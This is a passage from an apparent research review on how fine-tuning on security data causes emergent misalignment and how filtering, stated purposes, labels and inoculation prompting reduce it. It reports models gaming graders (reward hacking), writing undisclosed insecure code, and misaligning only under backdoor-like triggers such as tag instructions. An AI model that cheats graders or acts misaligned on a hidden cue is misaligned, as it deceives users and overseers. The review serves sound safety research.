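The first signal, α, is how often this type of failure emerged in earlier runs. The second, γ, is the coherence score for the failure in question. The third, B, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure, which serves as a measure of how broadly the data corrupts a model. The fourth, b, is how often the target model already picks the misaligned option. With each signal rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

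p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

γ and B are highly correlated (r = 0.97), and the forecasts are just as good without γ. The minus sign on γ therefore does not mean that data aimed at a failure makes that failure less likely.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 426 cases involving five stronger models and nine datasets held out from fitting. It reached an AUROC of 0.801. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The method's balanced accuracy was 69.7% on a test set resampled to have equal numbers of both outcomes.

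Asking leading models for a probability worked much less well, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65 across the 17 models tested. Balanced accuracy was about chance for both GPT-5.6 Sol (48.8%) and Fable 5 (51.0%). When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, though its probabilities were still poorly calibrated. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in extracting the right information from the dataset.

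Even a balanced accuracy of 69.7% leaves a developer with many false alarms, because most datasets do not cause most failures. About 22% of the test cases went wrong. Suppose that 22 of 100 cases go wrong and that the forecaster misjudges about 30% of both the bad cases and the good ones. (Balanced accuracy reflects only the average of the two error rates, so they could differ.) It would then catch about 15 of the 22 bad cases, miss the other seven, and raise about 23 or 24 false alarms among the 78 good ones. Only about 15 of 39 alarms would be right. An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely or run a small trial, but hardly a reason to throw a dataset away.

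The forecaster also assesses datasets better than it predicts how a particular model will respond to one. Only b depends on the target model, and it adds little.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to help a classifier decide which rows to delete. They first tried this on a labelled mixture in which a quarter of the rows were coding help with deliberately shallow solutions. These rows are the closest the study comes to insecure code, because the flaw is in the quality of the answer rather than in anything it openly says. Without the forecasts, the classifier caught 2% of these rows, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the forecasts, it caught 21%, so most still went undetected.

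They also filtered 1,000 rows of UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and trained models on what remained. On the multiple-choice tests, filtering with the forecasts gave the lowest or joint-lowest added misalignment on all four models in the main comparison, but the gains were mostly tiny. Training on the full data raised Qwen3.5-4B's average rate of misaligned choices by 2.05 percentage points, and filtering cut that increase to 0.92. For GPT-4.1, filtering cut the increase only from 1.28 to 1.17, while deleting the same number of rows at random cut it to 0.73.

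The benefit of filtering is unclear in open-ended conversations. The researchers used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model holds a long simulated conversation with the model under test and another scores how concerning the tested model's behaviour is. Over 1,500 conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 2.95 out of 10 after training on the full data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, too close to tell apart. UltraChat is fairly clean, so there may have been little to remove. When the researchers added 100 sycophantic rows to 900 ordinary ones, filtering reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice tests by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

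None of the 32 datasets is a security corpus, and the method is untested on exploit writeups. The auditor might well describe a collection of attacks as strongly corrupting even if the users in it had asked for every attack.

### Persona vectors

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that an answer would push it towards a bad character. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or dishonesty. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using these vectors to flag suspicious training data. Their score for a record, the projection difference, is

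score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the training answer, y′ is the answer the model would give by itself, and a is the model's internal activity. A high score means that the training answer lies further in the direction of the trait than the model's own answer does. The subtraction is useful because a model has little to learn from an answer that it would have given anyway.

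In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score on four datasets: bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was sound and half was flawed. They removed the highest-scoring records, retrained the model and had another model judge how evil its answers were. The score worked well for medical advice and opinions, where the flawed answers are close to evil. It was less reliable for maths mistakes, and a faster version that leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed completely.

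Insecure code was a weak test, because training on the full mixture gave Qwen2.5-7B an evil score of only about 1% and did not misalign Llama 3.1 8B at all. But when Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen only on the records that the screening methods ranked as most harmful, its score was about ten times higher. A dataset that looks safe on average can therefore contain a small group of records that cause most of the harm, and adding or removing other data could bring out their effect.

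Scoring 1,000 records took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 57 seconds with the faster version. Kowal and colleagues' own method combines persona vectors with gradients (described below). It was the most accurate of the four methods they compared on the main test, but it took 1,170 seconds and used answers from a model that had already gone through the training.

A high score does not show how much harm a record will do. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false facts that look harmless but can still cause misalignment. For each fact, they generated one set of answers with a model instructed to assert it and another with a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The instructed answers caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Persona vectors for traits such as dishonesty distinguished both sets from matched true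 answers but gave the two sets similar scores. Content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of the records in any false-fact dataset, although they caught 76–99% of openly bad medical and financial advice.

This matters for security data because developers often want to keep the flaw in a record but change how the record presents it. If persona vectors respond mainly to the falsehood or the flaw, the record may score about the same before and after the change, even if the change makes training safer. Persona vectors also measure only the traits that someone thought to include.

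### Comparing gradients

When a model trains on a record, the gradient is the direction in which that record pushes the weights. Two records that look nothing alike can push in similar directions. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared gradients to look for a link between insecure code and the misaligned answers it causes. They collected clearly misaligned answers from two models already trained on insecure code. They computed compressed gradients for those answers and for the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples from the original emergent misalignment study. They then scored each code example by how similar its gradient was, on average, to those of the misaligned answers.

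An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in the misaligned version of Mistral Small and 60.4% of the time in the misaligned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. This is good evidence of a link, since the two sets of code look so alike. But the method cannot screen data in advance, because in the same models before insecure-code training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, close to chance. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because there is no misbehaviour to trace before training.

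A developer could get around this by training a trial model, letting it become misaligned and tracing the cause. That requires a full round of training and testing, and the trial model may need to be the same as the final one. When Reddy and colleagues used the misaligned Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's bad answers, insecure examples scored higher than secure ones only 24.7% of the time. A filter based on those scores would have tended to remove the secure code.

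The method looks more useful against refusal erosion, where a developer can supply examples of harmful compliance from the start. Reddy and colleagues compared 43,469 unsafe answers from an existing safety dataset with all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used general training set. They computed the gradients using a small Qwen model with no special training, which took about an hour on eight high-end processors. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 closest to the unsafe answers and trained three other small models on the rest. Compared with training on the full data, this reduced the success rate of an automated attack that adds an optimised string to a harmful request from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo.

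### What filtering costs a security model

Filtering is especially awkward for a security corpus, because the records that look most harmful may be the ones that teach the skill. As a baseline for their own method, Reddy and colleagues had a language model score each Tulu 3 example for safety from 0 to 5. They told it to reserve 5, the worst score, for content such as "promotion or instruction of illegal or harmful actions". An exploit writeup would probably score 4 or 5 and be removed, even if it is an honest account of an attack. A plausible function with a loose check and no comments, the kind of record that caused emergent misalignment, would probably score 0 and stay in the data.

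Gradient filtering might have a different problem, removing too many examples that contain errors. Among the Tulu 3 examples where a model writes code to solve maths problems, the removed ones were 1.71 times as likely as the retained ones to contain a Python error message. Simple requests for a Python function were also over-represented in the data removed from another part of the dataset. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. But realistic attempts at capture-the-flag puzzles are full of failed commands and error messages, so a filter with this tendency could remove much of the data that teaches a model to recover from mistakes.

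Removing too much data can also make a model less safe. The table shows how often the same attack succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B after each kind of filtering.

| Share of data removed | Filtering by a language model's safety scores | Filtering by gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that, past a certain point, filtering by safety score removes examples that support safety. Both methods removed an unusually large share of the parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests, and one of the removed examples they print is a plain refusal. A security developer who deletes everything that mentions an attack could likewise delete the examples that teach a model when to decline.

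The published results on how filtering affects skill are encouraging but do not cover security. Models trained on the filtered Tulu 3 dataset usually stayed close to the originals in programming, maths, medicine and general knowledge. Kowal and colleagues kept only the safest 5% of a chat dataset, and the model trained on it followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset. In both cases the filter removed material that was not the main source of the skill. No public study seems to measure how much security skill a model loses when a developer filters a security corpus.

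The effect of filtering would not be difficult to measure. A developer could train one model on the full corpus, one on the filtered corpus and one on a random selection of the same size as the filtered corpus, then test all three on a capture-the-flag benchmark and the EM questions. The GPT-4.1 result from Chen and colleagues shows why the random selection is important. Filtering a small corpus could greatly reduce what the model learns. CTF-Dojo's gains came from only 486 successful attempts, and removing a fifth of them would leave 389.

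Until someone has made that measurement, it seems better to use these scores to choose records for human review than to delete records automatically. Some flagged records will be easy to save by moving the flaw from the answer to the prompt and asking for an explanation or a repair. That doesn't work for a model that has to attack practice systems, because its answers must contain the attack. For those records, the developer can still change what the prompt and answer say about why the attack is there.

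## Stating a legitimate purpose and labelling the flaw

Suppose a record asks for a login function, and the answer is one that an attacker can bypass. A developer who wants to keep the code can still edit the text around it. The request can give a legitimate reason for wanting a flawed function, such as a class on secure programming. The answer can explain the flaw and warn against misusing it. The record can also carry a fixed label, such as "vulnerable". Most of the evidence on EM concerns the reason in the request. Tests of warnings and labels have mostly measured other outcomes, such as refusals or the security of the code a model writes.

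### A legitimate reason in the request

In one control dataset from the original emergent misalignment (EM) study, users asked for the insecure code and gave a reason. The answers were the same as in the main dataset, but the wording of the request and the stated purpose varied from record to record. Giordani mentions testing a security scanner as one such purpose. Models fine-tuned on this control dataset showed no EM on the standard questions, so Evans and his co-researchers concluded in a conference abstract that a benign motivation "prevents this misalignment".

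They think this happens because the request makes the answer compatible with good intentions. A helpful teacher would write the same program for a student who asked for an example of a security hole, so training can make the code more likely without making the assistant's character worse.

Giordani found that the two kinds of record push the model's weights in different, often opposing directions, which supports part of this explanation. The opposition may be partly an artefact, because Giordani first subtracted the average gradient. If A and B are the average gradients of two equally large datasets, subtracting their joint average leaves (A − B)/2 for one and −(A − B)/2 for the other, which point in opposite directions even if A and B are nearly the same. The result is still good evidence that the model responds differently to the two kinds of request, but weak evidence that one kind undoes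 the effect of the other.

A result from outside security also fits. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models the same false facts in two ways, then used a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to check whether each model still represented the true fact as true. Among models that had learned from instructed answers, the ones that still favoured the truth internally were the most misaligned (r = 0.96, leaving out one unusual fact). Misalignment seems to come from asserting something that the model still represents as false. An assistant that supplies flawed code on request doesn't claim the code is sound, so it has less of this conflict. The other method, which presented the facts in a coherent story where they were true, caused less misalignment, but largely because the models came to accept the facts. A security developer can't copy that, since a model that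 accepted vulnerable code as safe would be useless.

### The 2026 retest

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the educational control with the original datasets and tested for conditional misalignment. As a cue, they wrapped each EM question in text that resembled the training requests and mentioned class materials and legitimate purposes. The text also included a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors, whereas the users in the training data had asked for intentional flaws.

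On the plain questions, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers, as in the original study. Inside the wrapper, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven training runs. One of these answers was that women belong in the kitchen. Versions trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the wrapper, so the wrapper alone does not explain the result. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time inside the wrapper and 0.4% when the researchers put the questions in a coding template.

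Stating a reason still greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1. In another set of runs, the model gave misaligned answers inside the wrapper 8.0% of the time when the training requests had given a reason, compared with 64.1% when they had not. The remaining misalignment is a problem for a security product because its users will often mention classes, audits and authorised tests, and a developer who asks only the plain questions won't detect it.

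Dubiński and colleagues found that the source of the training answers also matters. The original insecure code came from Claude, so GPT-4.1 was learning to imitate another model. To create on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained, they had GPT-4.1 write its own insecure answers to about 4,500 of the tasks. Three judge models checked that each answer contained a real vulnerability. They then repeated the experiment with bad security advice instead of code, on both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B.

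| Model and data | Who wrote the answers | No reason given in training, plain questions | Reason given in training, wrapped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | Claude | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | GPT-4.1 | 51.4% | 3.3% |
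| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | Qwen3-32B | 46.4% | 1.3% |

Combining a stated reason with self-written answers removed the misalignment that these questions could detect in GPT-4.1. A second way of generating the code gave nearly the same result (7.3% with Claude's answers and 0.05% with GPT-4.1's own). Without the reason, self-written answers were not enough, and for bad security advice they increased misalignment.

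A likely explanation is that a model that already writes insecure code when asked politely has little to learn from its own insecure answers. The request is enough to explain the insecure code, so training doesn't need to change the assistant's character. Another model's answers contain habits that the request doesn't explain. If this is right, training a model on its own answers has a drawback, because developers usually add flawed examples to teach a model something it can't yet do. One compromise would be to let the model attempt hard exercises many times and train it on the successful attempts.

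### Where a stated reason may not be enough

A model can learn a behaviour that is fine in one setting and carry it into another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on answers that were appropriate in context. In one dataset, the answers encouraged researchers to keep and share their research data. After this training, the models gave misaligned answers to 11.9–31.2% of questions about sensitive data, such as what a mobile app should do with its users' information, up from 0.2–2.4%. They gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of the EM questions.

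The researchers wrote the privacy questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. None of the datasets concerned security, but a model that learns from practice exercises to supply working exploits might also supply them for systems the user has no right to access, and the EM questions would not reveal this.

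Training a model on thousands of examples in which users give a reason and receive vulnerable code may also weaken its refusals. The model may learn to accept any reason, and anyone can claim to be teaching a class. The 2026 retest used harmless questions, so it does not show whether a model trained this way is easier to persuade to comply with harmful requests. A developer could test this by giving the fine-tuned model requests that the original model refuses, with false but plausible reasons added.

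### Answers rewritten with warnings

The largest test of rewritten answers used CyberLLMInstruct, the dataset that made models much easier to manipulate. ElZemity and colleagues reworded its records while trying to keep the technical content. They added three things to each record:

- a warning about possible misuse and its ethical implications
- a statement about legal limits and responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately so that its owner can fix it
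- an explanation of how defenders can use the information.

They needed another model to do this for nearly 55,000 records. They tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, which either refused to process the material or were impractical at that scale. They chose DeepSeek-R1, partly because they could run it on their own machines and partly because it has fewer safeguards. They then trained the same four models on the reworded records and ran the same garak probes. The table shows the failure rates for Mistral 7B.

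| Heading | Before training | After training on the original records | After training on the reworded records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Data and model poisoning | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Improper output handling | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Excessive agency | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
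| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. Under six of the seven headings, every model failed less often after training on the reworded records than before any training. Under the seventh, misinformation, failure rates rose from 14.9–17.6% to 19.0–22.4%. ElZemity and colleagues describe this as a problem for most of the models, but their table shows it for all four. The misinformation probes include requests for code that can lead a model to invent software packages, and a warning about misuse has no bearing on whether a package exists.

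These large improvements came from changing the records while keeping every topic in the dataset. It is less clear whether the added warnings caused them, because DeepSeek-R1 may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to safety, such as making them clearer or more consistent. One hint of this is that failures fell under embedding weaknesses, a heading that includes questions about prime numbers. Legal and ethical warnings shouldn't make a model better at those. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained more models on records that DeepSeek-R1 had rewritten without adding warnings.

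ElZemity and colleagues also conclude that their method preserves "technical utility", but they did not test the security knowledge of the models trained on reworded records. Their timings give some reason to doubt the conclusion. They attribute the original models' speed on the tests partly to quick refusals, and the models trained on reworded records were slightly faster (65 minutes for Mistral 7B, compared with 69 for the original). These models may therefore be refusing a lot, perhaps including questions that a security analyst needs answered. The CyberMetric test from the group's earlier paper would be an easy way to check.

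Nor did they ask the EM questions, before or after the rewording, so there is no known EM for it to cure.

Naik, Rao and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Emergent (Mis)Alignment*. They took an Amazon code model with no alignment training and trained it on about 3,000 records covering 47 types of software weakness. The requests were malicious, and the answers differed across four versions of the data: insecure code alone, insecure code with an educational explanation, secure code alone, and secure code with an explanation.

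The model trained on insecure code with explanations often did worse on safety than the one trained on insecure code alone. On requests designed to get around a model's safeguards, the model trained on secure code was the safest, followed by those trained on secure code with explanations, insecure code, and insecure code with explanations. Naik and colleagues suspect that a warning placed after unsafe content confuses either the fine-tuned model or the model that judges its answers.

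These records may also teach a model to comply first and warn afterwards. That would help reconcile the two studies, because ElZemity and colleagues reworded whole records, including the requests, whereas Naik and colleagues attached the explanation to an answer that had already given a malicious user the code. The studies also differ in their models, data and tests, so this is only one possible explanation. Naik and colleagues stress that theirs was a small experiment on one model and that humans did not systematically check the judge's scores. Neither group compared a warning before the code with the same warning after it, which would be a useful experiment that needs few resources.

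### Labels on vulnerable code

A label is much shorter than a rewritten answer, and a program can label every record. The simplest hope is that a model trained on code labelled "do not use" will learn not to write such code.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. Every version of the training data included ordinary clean code, but each treated vulnerabilities differently. Enkhbayar then asked the models to write functions that could easily contain a flaw, such as database queries, and counted how many of them were flawed.

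| Training data | Outputs with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code with no label | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code labelled as insecure | 76.7% |
| Written descriptions of vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as stories about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The labels made little difference to the code, and the model trained on labelled code repeated the warning in every output. It had learned that vulnerable code follows the warning, and it reproduced both.

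The percentages are all consistent with 30 outputs per model. If so, the labelled and unlabelled versions differ by only two outputs, and a test that small could miss a modest benefit from labelling. It is also too small to establish whether written descriptions make a model's code worse, since the difference between 16.7% and 33.3% would be only five outputs. The main result is clearer, because a rise from five outputs to 23 is very unlikely to be chance.

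Enkhbayar also examined a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and found the same internal features active when it wrote vulnerable code with and without a warning. Enkhbayar takes this to mean that the model does not distinguish describing a flaw from committing one. But both outputs contain the vulnerable code, so we should expect some overlap.

Enkhbayar did not test behaviour outside coding, where the result could be quite different. A vulnerable function under a "do not use" comment is bad code, but the flaw isn't hidden from the user. If the original insecure-code data is harmful because its flaws are undisclosed, a label in the answer might prevent EM even though it fails to prevent vulnerable code.

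Other researchers have used labels to control a model while it writes. In *Efficient Avoidance of Vulnerabilities in Auto-completed Smart Contract Code Using Vulnerability-constrained Decoding*, Storhaug, Li and Hu (2023) trained a model to write smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, with a short label naming the type of flaw at the start of each vulnerable line. When the model was in use, they set the probability of every label to zero. A model about to write a labelled line then had to continue in some other way, which was often safer. In a test on 176 contracts, the method identified 62% of the vulnerable code and avoided 67% of what it identified, or about 42% of the total.

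This method depends on the same behaviour that made Enkhbayar's labels fail. The model reliably writes the warning before the flaw, so a program can watch for the warning and block it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) applies a similar idea to general text. During pre-training, a special tag appears at random points in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. When the model is in use, the search for the next words avoids continuations likely to produce the tag.

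He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, steered a model toward either secure or vulnerable code without changing its weights. They trained a prefix for each, which is a short sequence of numbers that the model processes before the user's prompt. The training data was about 1,600 programs from before and after security fixes. Training used only the lines that a fix had changed to adapt the prefixes for security, and on the remaining lines it kept the model close to its original predictions. The original model, CodeGen, wrote secure code 59.1% of the time. The secure prefix raised that to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%.

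He and Vechev report that the code worked about as well as before, though *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites later work in which this kind of tuning could make code less likely to work correctly. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, so any bad behaviour learned from the vulnerable programs would have to be in the prefix, which a developer can leave out of the product. The method suits a company that wants safer code from an existing model, but it is less suitable for teaching a model a large new skill because the prefixes are only about 0.1% of the model's size.

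### When a label becomes a switch

A label that reliably separates flawed examples from good ones can affect much more than the code a model writes. In the trigger experiment from the original EM study, models trained to write insecure code after a particular phrase, and secure code otherwise, gave misaligned answers only after that phrase. The researchers created this hidden trigger, known as a backdoor, on purpose, but a developer who marks every vulnerable record with the same phrase in the prompt would produce data with the same structure.

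Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar case in which the marker was only a formatting instruction. The training data contained 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally on ordinary prompts. When a prompt included the tag instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the EM questions. The tags had no connection with Hitler or with harm, but they were the easiest way to tell the two kinds of record apart.

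This makes the position of a label important. A label in the prompt signals which behaviour to produce, so it can become a cue for conditional misalignment. When the label is in the answer, the model writes it and so discloses the flaw to the user. Evans's account of EM suggests that labelling the flaw in the answer should be safer, because an assistant that discloses a flaw is not acting like a malicious one. This is only a prediction, because apart from trigger experiments like these, there seems to be no public test of how labelled vulnerable code affects a model's answers to the EM questions.

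The test would need little new material, because the insecure and secure code datasets are already public. Researchers could train three models on the same mixture of insecure and secure code, one with the label in the prompt, one with the label in the answer and one with no label. They could then ask each model the EM questions on their own, with the label, and with words a real user might type, such as "vulnerable" or "insecure". The questions with users' words matter most for a security assistant, because a developer can remove an artificial label from the product but can't stop users from asking about vulnerabilities.

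## Adding an instruction during training and removing it in use

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a model's tendency to link bad behaviour to a fixed phrase in the prompt. The developer requests or permits the unwanted behaviour in an instruction added to the training records, trains the model as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

The method resembles adding varied educational reasons to the requests, but the added text is usually identical in every record and doesn't have to give a legitimate purpose. One of the most widely tested instructions describes the model as malicious and evil.

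### Why an instruction can limit what a model learns

Suppose a record contains a request x and an answer y with a security hole. The developer puts an instruction c in front of the request and leaves the answer unchanged. Training then minimises −log p(y | c, x) instead of −log p(y | x). In use, the model receives only the request.

Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, and an instruction to write flawed code makes the flaws easier to predict. If the model gives the next token of the training answer a probability p, the loss pushes up its score for that token with a strength of 1 − p. Without the instruction, an ordinary assistant might give a probability of 0.1 to the token that begins an insecure check, so the push would be 0.9. If the instruction raised that probability to 0.9, the push would fall to 0.1, and making the model more malicious would improve its predictions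 only slightly. The model still has to learn the rest of the answer, such as the names of library functions, because the instruction does little to help predict it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose roughly this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* and test it with invented characters. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) called it Alice, and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made it answer in German as Bob too. The Alice prompt therefore kept the German from spreading to Bob only if the model already expected Alice to speak it. In a similar experiment with capital letters, the Alice prompt worked less well, so the effect is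 not fully reliable.

### Insecure code and other flawed answers

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original insecure-code dataset, with a system prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. After training, with the prompt removed, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the EM questions. The same prompt worked on two other datasets that cause EM, one with examples of cheating on simple tasks and one with only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It also worked on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B, where EM was already weaker.

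The content of the instruction mattered. A longer instruction telling the model that its code often had a subtle error also greatly reduced EM. A near copy that didn't mention the error did not, and neither did a meaningless string. Calling the model malicious almost eliminated EM, while calling it evil had much less effect.

The inoculated models still wrote highly insecure code on the test tasks when the instruction was absent. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to keep the narrow behaviour and lose the broad one. They suggest that the insecure coding survived because the instruction described malice and not the flaw in the code. This result helps a developer who wants a model to learn an attack technique, but it is a problem for one building a coding assistant, since an assistant that leaves undisclosed security holes in its users' programs has failed even if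 it behaves well otherwise.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that describe the unwanted habit itself. They used four tasks in which the training answers taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the habit before training, and compared that with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the two.

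| Bad habit in the training answers | What the added instruction asked for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs | Code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with users about their maths solutions | Treating the user's solution as correct | 0.57 |
| Giving restaurant reviews a higher score if they mention ambience | Scoring those reviews higher | 0.90 |
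| Abusive replies to Reddit posts | A mean or harassing reply | 0.69 |

The coding result is the most relevant to security. Wichers and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2 7B entirely on answers that cheat by returning the value the visible test expects. With two of the four instructions, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original. They think it learned Python syntax and how to follow requests from the bad answers, without learning to cheat by default.

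The correlations fit the theory, since an instruction that doesn't change a model's predictions can't make the training answers less surprising. But the 0.57 for coding comes from another model, Mixtral Instruct. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen2 model cheat, so the researchers couldn't use this measure to choose between them. Some still worked well in training, perhaps because they made cheating more probable without making it common enough to show up in a sample. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In the maths task, changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made it much less effective.

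Inoculation can suppress a bad habit without teaching the model the correct behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim in a rebuilt version of the maths task. A model trained this way on careless code reviews might likewise stop approving bad code but still be unable to find the flaws in it.

Some of the apparent benefit may also come from the change of prompt itself. Inoculated models are trained with one prompt and tested with another, and any such change can make learned behaviour less likely to appear. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven of the earlier experiments to check for this effect. On insecure code, the instruction describing insecure code lowered EM, but the one describing general misalignment did not. An irrelevant sentence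 also lowered EM significantly. Rewording the successful instruction from record to record removed its benefit, which suggests that the model had been relying on the fixed text.

These experiments used weaker models and a single training run for each result, so they don't overturn the work on GPT-4.1. There is also evidence that the instruction's meaning contributes to the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers three models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to its abstract, strong inoculation cut EM from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that brought out the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some protection remained even when the instruction was present during testing, which a change of prompt between training and testing would not explain.

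### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where a model could fool the automatic grader instead of solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the misalignment that came with cheating included reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with malicious people.

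During training, the researchers then added a system prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but their broader misalignment fell by 75–90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who also report that Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn in pre-training to associate cheating with bad characters, and that permission to cheat interrupts this association.

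Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. They ran the training five times with permission to cheat and five times without. The models trained with permission ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no measurable benefit from this method in a replication at the UK AI Security Institute. Average misalignment was highest with the instruction that asked the model to cheat. But misalignment was low on most of their tests and the error bars were wide, and the researchers agree that these results are hard to interpret.

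Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in training environments. The model's answers then endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. This gives security developers a reason not to assume that articles about ethical hacking in the pre-training data will have the same effect as an instruction in the training prompt.

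Fine-tuning on a security corpus differs from Anthropic's setting, which used reinforcement learning. There, the model writes its own attempts with the permission already in the prompt, whereas the answers in supervised fine-tuning usually come from a person or another model. Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before acting, and many security records contain no such reasoning. Finally, Dubiński and colleagues suspect that cheating on a test is less strongly associated with evil than writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user, so the permission had a weaker association to counter in Anthropic's setting.

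In a setup closer to SFT, MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that cheating was fine, and fine-tuned a model on the result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this did not prevent misalignment, particularly on tests where the model acts as an agent. A security company that adds statements of permission to existing exploit writeups would be doing much the same thing.

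The wording may need to differ too. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen notes that general permission worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas his work with Wichers and colleagues needed instructions specific to the misbehaviour. As an exception, a general instruction worked on insecure code in GPT-4.1, but the same kind of instruction failed when Riché and Warncke tried it on a weaker model.

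### When the behaviour comes back

Tan and colleagues noticed early on that other system prompts could bring EM back, including one telling the inoculated insecure-code model that it writes secure code. In the title of the first version of *Inoculation Prompting*, they claimed that inoculation "can suppress" traits, but they softened this to "can reduce trait expression" in the conference version.

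In a follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues tested eight versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant. The models also gave misaligned answers under system prompts that sound harmless, such as one asking for truthfulness. Prompts that encouraged bluntness and political incorrectness had an especially strong effect. Across all the prompts, including the original instruction, up to 31% of answers were misaligned. The harmless-sounding prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code.

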